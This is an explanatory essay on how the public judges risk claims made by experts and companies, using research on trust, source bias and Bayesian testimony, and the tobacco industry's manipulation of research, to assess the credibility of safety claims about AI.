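# Public trust in technical experts and the credibility of AI safety claims

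## How people judge a risk claim they cannot check

Public trust in technical experts is the willingness of people outside a field to rely on what people inside it tell them. Psychologists and sociologists began studying it during the disputes over nuclear power, and have since studied it in relation to pesticides, vaccines, genetically modified food and artificial intelligence (AI). Hardly anyone who takes a prescribed drug, boards an aircraft or lives near a chemical plant can work out the danger alone, so almost everyone judges the people who say they have worked it out.

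Claims about AI risk are unusually hard for listeners to check. When a company announces that its new model is safe to release, it is giving a reassurance, meaning a statement that a technology or product is safe or that its risk is low. To check it, a listener would need access to the model, the results of the company's tests, and enough skill to tell a rigorous test from a weak one. When a researcher says that AI could kill everyone, that is a warning, meaning a statement that a technology or product is dangerous. Even other specialists cannot check this warning in any ordinary way, because it concerns an event that has not happened and systems that may not yet exist. People still have to decide how to respond to both statements, including whether to use the product and whether to back a law.

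In everyday speech, "I trust them" can mean several things. Trust is the willingness to rely on someone's word or decisions when one cannot check them. Trustworthiness is whether the source deserves that reliance, whatever people think of it. People may distrust a careful toxicologist and trust a fraudster. Credibility is how far a listener believes a particular claim because of who makes it. Usage varies in the literature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes substantial disagreement among philosophers about what trust is. Ortwin Renn and Debra Levine's *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication* (1991) reserves "credibility" for something closer to reputation, the confidence that many people share in a source because of its record.

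### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that trust benefits the person who gives it only when it is well placed. She therefore rejects the view, common among institutions that people disbelieve, that low trust is the problem and higher trust the cure. Investors, including seasoned professionals, handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than the disease. A general rise in trust would have protected the children but increased the investors' losses.

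In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls more trust a "stupid aim" and says the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and withhold trust from the rest. O'Neill also considers the phrase "rebuilding trust" misleading, because trust is something other people give. An institution can only deserve trust and provide evidence that it does. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, which makes it vulnerable to its customers.

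Opinion polls reveal little about how people judge a risk claim they cannot check. In a 2007 poll by the British firm Ipsos MORI, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls measure attitudes to a type of person but leave out judgements about individuals. For example, a customer may think poorly of bank managers in general but well of her own. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, O'Neill says that polls have their uses but cannot show whether trusting someone is a good idea. A survey of how many people believe AI companies therefore measures the companies' standing with the public but does not show whether they have earned it.

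Trustworthiness is much harder to measure. One reason, O'Neill argues, is that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness for their deceit to work. Outsiders must therefore look for indirect signs of honesty, competence, reliability and motive. Audits, professional qualifications and rules on declaring interests exist partly to provide such signs, but they often do it badly. O'Neill describes doctors who give patients consent forms that the patients cannot understand. Even if the doctors are trustworthy and the forms are complete, the patients are no better able to judge. A long technical account of an AI model's safety tests can be just as unhelpful to lay readers, even if it is honest.

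O'Neill's passing empirical claims are less reliable than her argument for well-placed trust, which doesn't depend on whether trust has declined. In the 2009 lecture, she says polls generally show a decline in trust while systems of accountability grew, but in the later talk she finds little evidence of decline in the polls.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, the risk psychologists Bearth and Siegrist (2022) object to the "trust deficit model", which treats the public as lacking trust, just as an older view treated it as lacking knowledge. Calling low trust a deficit assumes that someone knows how worried people ought to be and is the right person to trust. Neither assumption is safe with AI, because specialists themselves disagree about the size of the danger.

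### What listeners judge in place of the evidence

To explain how listeners judge a message, Renn and Levine use a model of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s. A person who can follow a message and cares about it weighs the arguments one by one. Someone who lacks the ability or the interest forms an opinion from cues such as the standing of the source, an apparent consensus, a loaded word like "dump", or the number of arguments. In practice, listeners do both. Someone who cares a great deal about AI may still be unable to follow a dispute about how to test it, and will rely on cues for that part.

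The speaker's perceived qualities are the most important cues for judging a risk claim. Renn and Levine list five: competence, objectivity, fairness to other points of view, consistency, and good will. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A speaker with an obvious stake cannot pass for objective but may still win trust by treating opposing arguments fairly. But nothing makes up for persistent inconsistency. Renn and Levine acknowledge that much of the evidence behind the list comes from laboratory experiments on students, many from the 1950s and 1960s, when audiences deferred to experts more readily.

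Richard Peters, Vincent Covello and David McCallum, in a 1997 study of environmental risk communication, gave a shorter list: knowledge and expertise, openness and honesty, and concern and care. Research on trust in scientists uses nearly the same categories. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* used twelve questions to measure perceived competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, and asked separately how willing people were to make themselves vulnerable to scientists' guidance. This distinction matters because a person may think well of scientists and still not follow their advice. Some psychologists also separate warmth from morality. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* points out that people can find a politician both friendly and immoral, so they may like a spokesman without thinking him honest.

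*'Follow the science'*, a study of trust in scientific experts during the coronavirus pandemic, cites earlier research finding that the public generally rates scientists' competence above their benevolence and integrity, and their openness lowest. If the same is true of AI developers, more credentials and technical detail would strengthen their perceived competence, which people already doubt least. Renn and Levine add that when someone publicly challenges an expert's competence, audiences rely on other cues, such as the interests they suspect the expert of having or the opinion of their own group.

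The psychologists Michael Siegrist, George Cvetkovich and Timothy Earle have argued for a rival account, in which people trust those who seem to share their values. Earle (2010), in *Trust in Risk Management*, distinguishes this trust, which rests on the relation between two parties, from confidence, which rests on the other party's past behaviour or on constraints on its future behaviour. For example, a patient may be confident that a surgeon operates well but doubt that the operation is in the patient's interest.

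*Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) tested these two kinds of trust against each other. In the study, 152 students in London estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, coach travel and mining, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures varied around the true value with a standard deviation of 5%, the other's with 20%. In the first sixteen rounds, the students saw the true figure after each answer and could learn which adviser was more accurate. They got no feedback in the next sixteen. A photograph and a short text represented each adviser. In the text, the adviser either agreed or disagreed with the student on five statements, such as "money matters more than most things".

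The experimenters measured trust partly by asking for ratings and partly by what the students did. If J is a student's estimate, B the better adviser's figure and W the worse one's, then

relative trust in the better adviser = |J − W| / (|J − W| + |J − B|).

A value of 0.5 means the student relied equally on both advisers. If the better adviser says 10 deaths per million, the worse says 20 and the student answers 14, the value is 6/10, or 0.6. Students averaged 0.61 when the government agency was the better adviser and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. They had learned which adviser was more accurate, but gave that adviser only a little more weight. They also gave more weight to advisers who shared their values, and to advisers of their own sex and age group. The effects of accuracy and shared values were additive, with no sign that one changed the other.

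Shared values were a poor guide in this experiment because an adviser's views on money have no bearing on the death rate from scuba diving. In other cases they are sometimes a better guide. Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argues that every risk assessment mixes science with judgement, beginning with the choice of what to count as harm. When an expert has made such choices on the listener's behalf, the listener can reasonably ask whether the expert cares about the same things.

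Students in the experiment also learned the true answer after every round, which listeners to AI claims mostly cannot do. Nobody can check a warning of human extinction against the outcome in time to learn from it. Reassurances get some feedback, but it is uneven, because a single disaster can refute one while years without a disaster confirm it only weakly. With so little record to go on, people probably rely more on their judgements of the speaker's motives and values.

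### The dispute over how much trust matters

If people who cannot judge a claim judge the speaker instead, their trust should predict how dangerous they think a technology is. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, expected this to hold mainly when people know little about the hazard. They asked 91 participants to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities in charge. Trust correlated strongly with judged risk and benefit for hazards the participants knew little about, but not significantly for familiar ones. This result became a standard explanation of why trust matters, and it seems to fit AI well.

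A larger study did not replicate the finding that trust is more closely tied to perceived risk among people who feel they know little about a hazard. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the original study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and preregistered the main analysis. Trust again went with lower perceived risk, but slightly more so among people who felt knowledgeable. A rise of one standard deviation in trust went with a fall in perceived risk of 0.15 standard deviations where knowledge was low and 0.18 where it was high. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the small original sample produced a false positive, or that the internet has since changed how people use authorities. Results also varied by hazard, with asteroid impacts fitting the original pattern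 and bicycles reversing it. The study did not include AI. For now, it is sensible to conclude that people who feel informed about a technology still rely on trust.

The same researchers found that trust mattered somewhat more to people who felt they had too little personal control over a hazard. They treat this finding as exploratory because they had not planned the analyses in detail. It could apply to AI too, since few people have any say in how companies build it, but the effect is again small.

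Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, doubts that trust deserves its prominence. Sjöberg (2001), in *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust*, puts the correlation between trust and perceived risk at about 0.3, so trust would account for roughly 9% of the variation in perceived risk between people. Belief that a technology has effects nobody yet knows about explained more of the variation, among politicians as well as the public. Experts on nuclear waste, by contrast, seemed to think that little in their field remained unknown. A listener can therefore consider an expert honest and able but still worry about effects that scientists have not yet discovered. Sjoberg and Wester Herber (2008), in *Too much trust in (social) trust?*, report that belief in opposed interests and goals also matters more than trust in the people in charge.

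This is a serious objection for AI. When a company describes how thoroughly it tested a model, it addresses doubts about its diligence, but not doubts about whether anyone's tests could find the model's faults.

Siegrist's side has softened its position but not abandoned it. *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model* (Earle and Siegrist, 2008), published in the same journal issue as Sjöberg's later paper, acknowledges that some researchers find a strong link between trust and perceived risk while others find almost none. *The social amplification of risk framework*, an overview of later research, still describes the processes that create and destroy trust as poorly understood. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) concludes that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group of respondents, and that most of the evidence comes from surveys, which reveal little about cause. People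 who dislike nuclear power may distrust its managers for that reason, and a survey would show the same correlation if the distrust had come first. Siegrist calls for experiments to determine which causes which.

*Factors Influencing Public Risk Perception of Emerging Technologies* (2023) pooled 272 papers on genetic modification, nanotechnology, information technology and AI, and found that higher trust goes with lower perceived risk overall. Correlations between trust and perceived risk in the earlier studies ranged from −0.801 to 0.176. The type of technology made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Siegrist's conclusion, though four new technologies cover a much narrower range of hazards than the range from bicycles to asteroids.

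Part of that spread may come from mixing reassurances with warnings. Pauer and colleagues note that people who trust an authority's warnings can come to see more danger, so in some fields trust and perceived risk rise together. Whether trust raises or lowers perceived risk depends on what the trusted source tells people. Siegrist and Cvetkovich, like Pauer and colleagues, asked about trust in the authorities who regulate or manage a hazard, and for most hazards the existence of such an authority is itself mildly reassuring. Findings about trust in these authorities bear more directly on an AI company's statement that its model is safe than on a researcher's statement that AI could kill everyone.

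### What historical cases can support

Experiments can separate causes, but they cannot reproduce years of dealings between an agency and a town. Historical cases can show what officials knew when they spoke, what they said, and when people stopped believing them. A well-documented case can establish that some kind of conduct made people lose trust in an institution, and by what steps, but not how often such conduct has that effect.

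O'Neill sharply criticizes judging a whole profession by individual cases. Commentators cite the auditors of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud, and suggest that auditors in general behave the same way. Trustworthy conduct seems normal and goes unrecorded. Individual examples cannot, even in principle, show whether a profession is trustworthy or whether it is getting worse.

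Suppose officials issue a hundred flat reassurances and five prove false. Historians will write about the five, so their readers will learn that flat reassurance ends in disaster, even though it does so only one time in twenty. Slovic's asymmetry principle is that trust is easier to destroy than to create. The same selection could make this seem true, because the destruction of trust leaves better records than its creation.

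It would help to compare two institutions that faced the same danger, one frank and one evasive, but such pairs are rare. The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011 comes closer than most cases, since many countries watched the same event. Bearth and Siegrist review studies of the news coverage, which found that American papers treated the accident as an isolated natural disaster, French and British media focused on the tsunami, and German and Swiss coverage turned to the safety of plants at home. Germany then brought forward its exit from nuclear power.

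Germany already had a long history of protest against nuclear power, and Bearth and Siegrist point out that each country's journalism grew out of attitudes already present there, so we cannot conclude that the coverage destroyed German trust in the operators. The fall in public acceptance also followed the loss of perceived benefits more closely than any rise in perceived risk, because German politicians were promising that clean and affordable alternatives were within easy reach. Trust probably fell too, but the comparison does not show how much this contributed to the fall in acceptance.

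## How a suspected motive changes what a claim is worth

People can ask what an institution stands to gain from a claim the first time they hear it, even if the institution hasn't had the years it takes to build a record. Suppose a firm announces that its new weedkiller is harmless. A listener who knows that the firm wants to sell the weedkiller can ask whether it would have said the same thing if its chemists had found a danger. If it would have, the announcement gives no evidence that the weedkiller is harmless, and the listener should believe roughly what they believed before.

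A firm's motive to call its weedkiller harmless takes away the support that its word would otherwise give the claim. The motive is not evidence that the weedkiller is dangerous, because a firm with a harmless product has just as strong a motive to call it harmless. Other support for the claim, such as test results that somebody else can repeat, keeps its value.

The same reasoning makes some statements more credible. If the firm withdraws the weedkiller and says that it causes cancer, a wish for sales can't explain the announcement, so the most likely explanation is that the chemists found evidence that it does. In the social psychologist Harold Kelley's terms, listeners "discount" the facts as the reason for a statement when a motive would explain it just as well, and "augment" them, or give them more weight, when the speaker had a motive to say the opposite.

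### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a speaker is more persuasive when he argues against his own interest. People read an argument for giving the courts either more power or less, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he did about as well as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which was against his interest.

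A speaker can be biased without being dishonest, and Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated the two in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), an experiment with 355 students that Wood (1978) describes more fully in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. The students read about a small town whose main employer could either overhaul its waste disposal, at some risk to its finances, or change gradually and perhaps ruin the local river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the river. The experimenters varied whether the students knew the lawyer to have a background with industry or with environmental groups, and whether the audience was company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who lived off tourism.

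A lawyer who has always worked with environmentalists may see only their side of the question. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken call this a knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker believes what he says but has a skewed view of the facts. A lawyer who praises the river to people who love it may have a reporting bias, meaning that he is telling them what they want to hear. Students judged the former environmental lawyer to be sincere but less persuasive than the former industry lawyer. They judged the candidate who agreed with his audience to be insincere, and less persuasive than the candidate who risked annoying his listeners.

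The result for sincere speakers matters most for technical risk. Rules against lying and a reputation for candour address only reporting bias. An engineer who has spent five years building an AI model may report exactly what she believes about its safety, but a listener can still reasonably wonder whether that work has shaped her belief.

The evidence for this account is decent but uneven. Wood lists several experiments in which speakers who defied expectation seemed more honest and changed more minds, but notes that others did not find the predicted effects. In one of those, by Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom people had no expectations. Wood suspects that some experimenters failed to create the expectation they intended, since few measured it. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken also chose a dispute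 on which their students began with neutral opinions, whereas many people who hear claims about nuclear power or AI have already taken a side.

### Expertise makes a bias matter more

The people who know most about a product often work for the company that makes it, so listeners often have to weigh expertise against bias. Bias might matter less in an expert than in a layperson, because listeners focus on the expert's knowledge, or it might matter more. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, tested this by asking 121 students in Illinois to value used cars.

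Each student saw a long series of hypothetical cars, most with a guide price, an estimate from someone who had inspected and driven the car for half an hour, or both. The estimator was an ordinary driver, someone with a few classes in car repair, or an expert mechanic, and was also a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or independent. Birnbaum and Stegner define expertise as how closely a source's reports follow the truth, and bias as how far they tend to fall above or below it, so a source such as a used-car salesman may have a lot of both.

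The students did not ignore the biased sources. They corrected them. Among the 70 students who had to name a fair price, an estimate of $500 counted as $502 if it came from an independent source, $538 from the buyer's friend and $459 from the seller's friend. They then averaged the corrected estimate with the guide price and a faint initial impression, giving each a weight:

judged value = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂),

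where each s is a value in dollars and each w the weight it carries. Take a car with a guide price of $550 that the seller's friend, an expert mechanic, values at $700. With the weights and values that Birnbaum and Stegner estimated from the students' answers, the judged value is

(0.08 × 368 + 1 × 550 + 2.77 × 651) / (0.08 + 1 + 2.77) ≈ $619.

The same estimate from an expert who is the buyer's friend gives $673, a difference of $54. If both friends are ordinary drivers, the difference is only $29. Bias therefore mattered more when the friend was an expert, because the students corrected the estimate for bias and gave an expert's corrected figure more weight. For only two of the 70 students did bias matter less as expertise grew.

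An expert also had less influence if he was a friend of the buyer or the seller. A mechanic's estimate carried a weight of 4.33 when he was independent, 2.77 when he was the seller's friend and 2.63 when he was the buyer's friend, a drop of more than a third in either case. Friendship did not reduce the influence of ordinary drivers, who had little to begin with.

In the risk-estimate experiment by Twyman and colleagues, accuracy and shared values did not amplify each other in this way, probably because listeners could not tell which way to correct the estimates. The seller's friend has a motive to estimate too high, so a listener knows to adjust his figure down. A clash of values doesn't show whether an adviser's estimate is too high or too low, so listeners can only trust the adviser less.

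A listener can correct a biased price estimate by subtracting for the bias, because even a biased friend gives a lower figure for a worse car. This correction fails for a flat statement that a product is safe, because a company with a strong enough motive will say the same thing whether the product is safe or dangerous. A numerical estimate of the risk, even a flattering one, gives the listener more information.

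### Bayes' rule for testimony

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the exact amount by which a statement should change a belief. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply it to the reliability of the person speaking. The listener needs an estimate of how probable the danger was before anyone spoke, how probable the statement would be if the danger were real, and how probable it would be if there were none. Then

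P(danger, given the statement) = P(danger) × P(statement if dangerous) / [P(danger) × P(statement if dangerous) + P(safe) × P(statement if safe)].

The rule is easier to use with odds. A 10% chance of danger is odds of 1 to 9. The listener multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if the danger is real divided by its probability if it is not. A ratio above one raises the listener's belief in the danger, a ratio below one lowers it, and a ratio of one leaves it unchanged, as with the weedkiller firm that would have said the same thing either way.

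The figures in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new product is dangerous. The company that makes it will issue either a reassurance or a warning. The listener expects the company to reassure 95% of the time if the product is safe and 80% of the time if it is dangerous. An independent body would reassure 90% of the time if the product is safe and 20% if it is dangerous.

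| Source and statement | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reassures | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 8.6% |
| Company warns | 20% | 5% | 4 | 30.8% |
| Company warns, and listeners think warnings help it sell | 20% | 15% | 1.33 | 12.9% |
| Independent body reassures | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 2.4% |
| Independent body warns | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47.1% |

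In the first row, 100 of every 1,000 new products are dangerous and 900 are safe. The company reassures the public about 80 of the dangerous products and 855 of the safe ones, 935 in all. Hearing the reassurance therefore lowers a listener's estimate of the danger only from 10% to 8.6% (80 out of 935), even though the reassurance is true more than nine times out of ten. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from most products being safe to begin with.

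The company's warning has a much larger effect, mainly because a company with something to sell rarely warns without cause. If listeners think that a warning also advertises the product, as some critics of AI companies do, they will expect the company to warn more often about safe products. Raising that expectation from 5% to 15% lowers a listener's estimate that the product is unsafe, after hearing the warning, from 30.8% to 12.9%. The company's reassurance also loses most of its already small effect, and now brings the estimate down only to 9.5%. If listeners instead expect warnings about only 1% of safe products, a warning raises the estimate to 69%, well above the level that the independent body's warning produces. An admission against interest can therefore count for more than an independent finding, but only when listeners are nearly certain that the company would not have made it about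 a safe product.

The 80% in the first row could describe a company that finds the danger almost every time and usually hides it, or a completely honest company whose tests miss four dangers in five. The arithmetic is the same for both. Similarly, the students in Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's study marked down a speaker they considered sincere. A company that responds to doubts about its safety claims by insisting that it is honest may be addressing a doubt its listeners do not have.

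Hahn and colleagues also show that doubt about a source limits how much even strong evidence from it can change a belief. Suppose, again for illustration, that the company's tests are perfect, but the listener sees a 60% chance that it reports the results truthfully and a 40% chance that it reassures the public whatever they show. Its reassurance then lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 4.3%. More testing by the company can't lower that estimate further, because the remaining doubt is about whether it would publish a bad result, and reducing that doubt requires someone to check its reporting.

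The table also shows how credibility differs from trustworthiness. A company's trustworthiness depends on how often it reassures the public about dangerous products, but listeners can only guess that rate, and the company's credibility depends on their guess. If they guess badly, they will trust or distrust the company too much, even if they reason perfectly from that guess.

Ordinary people seem to combine source and evidence in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in Wales short dialogues in which one speaker made a claim, such as that a new drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". Students rated how convinced the other person in the dialogue should be. More experiments made the argument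 stronger, especially when the report came from *Science*, as Bayes' rule predicts. Changing the source had a larger effect than going from one experiment to fifty. However, the contrast between the sources was extreme, and the students' ratings may not reflect what would have convinced them personally.

### Misjudged motives, repeated claims and hardened distrust

A listener who uses Bayes' rule still has to estimate the probabilities, and people often judge motives badly. Birnbaum and Stegner ran a further experiment in which 60 students valued cars in turn for a buyer, for a seller and as a neutral assessor. The students corrected more for the other side's bias than for their own side's. When acting for the buyer, they took about $34 off an estimate from the seller's friend but added only $9 to one from the buyer's friend. When acting for the seller, they added $24 to the buyer's friend's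 estimate and took $15 off the one from the seller's friend. A critic of AI companies who asks about the companies' funding but never about that of campaign groups makes the same mistake, as does an investor who asks only about the campaign groups' funding.

People also use superficial likeness as a clue to whom to trust. Students in a study by Twyman and colleagues favoured advisers of their own sex and age group. The researchers had expected this because such people tend to have similar attitudes to risk. But the clue was worthless in this study, because the advisers' errors had nothing to do with sex or age.

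Sources can hide a motive too. In a 1962 experiment by Walster and Festinger, described in Macmillan's social psychology textbook, students heard a recording that they believed was a live conversation between two graduate students in the next room. They were more likely to adopt the speakers' opinions if they thought the speakers didn't know anyone was listening. People who seem unaware of an audience seem to have no reason to mislead it. Advertisers have since paid writers to pose as happy customers online and to include typing errors so that the posts look authentic. Tobacco companies hid their motive in a similar way, by using scientists with no visible tie to the industry.

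People may stop discounting a claim over time, even if they were right to suspect the motive behind it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave people articles on disputed questions, such as whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, and varied the publication named as the source. Readers at first discounted articles from untrustworthy publications, but their scepticism faded as they came to separate the content from its source. Someone who rightly doubts a company's safety claim may, a few months later, remember the claim but not who made it.

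Listeners can also make the mistake of counting a repeated claim as new evidence. They can multiply the likelihood ratios of several sources only if each source would have reached its view without the others. Suppose three independent bodies like the one in the table each test the product and issue a warning. The combined ratio is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, and the chance of danger rises from 10% to 98%. If two of them only read the third's report and agreed with it, the public still hears three warnings, but the ratio is 8 and the chance is 47%. Likewise, a company's reassuring test result can seem like four pieces of evidence, rather than one, when listeners also hear it from a regulator, a newspaper and an academic.

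According to Macmillan's textbook, people gain more confidence on questions of fact when someone unlike themselves agrees with them, because similar people may have picked up the same faulty information. This tendency helps when the difference is visible, but outsiders find it much harder to see that two laboratories with different names used the same data, or that the same argument persuaded a dozen researchers who warn about AI.

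A listener who takes someone for a liar should go beyond disbelief and think the opposite of what the liar says more likely, as Hahn and colleagues point out. This holds only if the source is more likely to make the statement when it is false than when it is true. Self-interest alone does not meet that condition. A company that wants sales will reassure the public about safe and dangerous products alike, which brings the likelihood ratio close to one but not past it.

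Some cases do meet the condition, such as companies that say nothing about safety until they have a problem. If such a company would issue a reassurance about 30% of its safe products and 60% of its dangerous ones, then a reassurance doubles the odds of danger, raising a 10% chance to 18%. A listener who reasons this way must also find the company's silence somewhat reassuring. Someone who is equally alarmed by the company's reassurances, warnings and silence is no longer learning anything from what it does.

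Distrust can grow without any such mistake, because a statement also changes the listener's view of the speaker. Suppose two people each see a 50% chance that a company always tells the truth and a 50% chance that it reassures the public no matter what. The first person thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's product is dangerous. After the company says it is safe, this person's belief that the company is truthful falls from 50% to 47%. The second person puts the chance of danger at 90%, so their belief that the company is truthful falls from 50% to 9%, since a truthful company would probably have admitted the danger. The reassurance still lowers the second person's estimate of the danger from 90% to 82%. But if the company then reassures the public about another product that this person thinks is equally likely to be dangerous, their estimate for that product falls only from 90%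 to 89%. Both people have reasoned correctly, but because their initial estimates of the danger differed, only the second now largely distrusts the company.

The same thing can happen to a warning. Wood predicted that when a speaker's position is very far from the listener's, the listener will attribute it to bias rather than to the facts, even if the speaker had no apparent motive to take that side. So when a researcher warns that AI could kill everyone, and sets back their own career by saying so, a person who finds the idea absurd may still conclude only that the researcher must have some reason other than the facts for saying it.

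## Conflicts of interest, from the tobacco companies to the AI companies

A conflict of interest is a stake, such as pay, shares or funding, that could bias what an expert finds or says. A toxicologist employed by a chemical company has one even if everything she writes is accurate. American cigarette makers are the best-documented case, because lawsuits forced them to release millions of internal documents.

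### How cigarette makers borrowed scientists' credibility

In December 1953, after medical journals had begun to publish evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer, the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine*, which draws on the work of the historian Allan Brandt, describes the advice they took from John Hill, president of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. A cynical public could dismiss the companies' own assurances that cigarettes were safe as self-serving, so Hill proposed that they call for more research and pay for it. University scientists would then appear to be still looking for the answer, and smokers had less reason to suspect them than to suspect the companies.

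The tobacco companies announced the plan in 1954 in an advertisement that ran in over 400 newspapers. Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the text, which fourteen companies and growers' associations signed. The signatories gave one direct reassurance, that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Much of the rest describes doubt among scientists and claims there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. The signatories promised a research committee led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", with an advisory board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business.

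Hill & Knowlton ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee from its own New York office. The executive director, W.T. Hoyt, was a Hill & Knowlton employee who had sold magazine advertising and had no scientific experience. The first full-time chairman, Timothy Hartnett, had signed the advertisement as president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. A board of academic scientists reviewed grant applications after the staff had screened them. But most grants funded basic research in fields such as genetics and immunology, and the industry later concluded that most of the research was not designed to test whether cigarettes were harmful.

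Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses internal documents to show why the companies funded research. They had formed their research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, for public relations, to convince people that nobody had proved smoking dangerous. From 1966 the companies' lawyers made many of its funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the Council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects" that lawyers helped to choose and design. When the dispute moved to second-hand smoke, the companies used the same method abroad. Notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London describe a plan for teams of scientists in key countries "to keep the controversy alive".

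Three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. From 1989 to 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects that outside scientists had reviewed, and 70% of these studied air pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4 million to projects that only its board of tobacco executives had reviewed, and almost two-thirds of these concerned second-hand smoke. The externally reviewed projects may have been good science, but Bero suggests that the companies paid for them to gain credibility and to draw attention to other pollutants.

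A scientist could therefore take tobacco money, report her results honestly and still help the companies. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a *Science* news report from the years when Congress and the Food and Drug Administration were pursuing the industry, describes how academics argued over this. Defenders said that the money was harmless if it paid for peer-reviewed research and had no conditions, and that young researchers needed it because federal grants were scarce. Critics replied that even independent researchers could help the industry claim that scientists were still in doubt. I think the two positions are compatible.

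 The defenders were judging single studies, while the critics were judging what the companies could do with a whole body of them.

Bero reports that industry-sponsored research tends to favour its sponsors, yet its methods are not consistently worse than those of other research, so checking the quality of each study would not have exposed the bias. In a sample of 106 review articles on passive smoking, only an author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted whether the article called it harmless; quality, peer review and year of publication made no difference. Tobacco companies also chose what to publish. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and its executives decided which results to release. A study linking lung cancer to green tea was published, while studies showing that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales were not.

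American cigarette sales rose from 369 billion in 1954 to 488 billion in 1961. Advertising and addiction could explain much of the increase, so the figures show only that the cancer findings did not stop the growth. Sugar companies had used the same method before the cigarette makers did. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, they set up a foundation in 1943 to fund favourable research, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

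### What the documents changed

Whistleblowers began circulating tobacco companies' internal documents in the mid-1990s, and legal settlements in 1998 released millions more. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* concludes that the documents severely hurt the industry's credibility. Until then, governments and health bodies had often treated the companies as legitimate partners. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* traces the end of that approach in tobacco control to the first research based on the documents, published in 1995.

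Courts and journals then stopped relying on the companies' word. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes how the 1998 settlement dissolved three industry bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research, and a 2006 ruling barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* lists journals that refuse tobacco-funded work, including *PLOS Medicine* since 2010 and the *BMJ* since 2013. Such a ban rejects sound studies along with biased ones, so the editors who adopted it had evidently given up on telling them apart.

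It is harder to establish whether the exposure damaged belief in industry-funded science generally. That would take answers to the same survey question from before and after the 1990s, and the surveys below were all done afterward. They show widespread suspicion of industry money, but that suspicion could have come from the conduct of drug or chemical companies, or from common sense.

### How people react when they learn who paid

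In *Trust and Mistrust in Americans' Views of Scientific Experts*, a Pew Research Center survey, Funk, Hefferon and colleagues (2019) asked 4,464 adults what would change their trust in a research finding.

| What people learn about the research | Trust it more | No difference | Trust it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are open to the public | 57% | 34% | 8% |
| An independent committee reviewed it | 52% | 37% | 10% |
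| The federal government funded it | 23% | 48% | 28% |
| An industry group funded it | 10% | 32% | 58% |

Among survey respondents who scored high on a test of scientific knowledge, 80% said that industry funding lowered their trust, compared with 30% of those who scored low. Teaching people more science may therefore make them harder for a company to convince. For each of the six professions in the survey, no more than two in ten respondents thought that members were open about conflicts of interest with industry all or most of the time.

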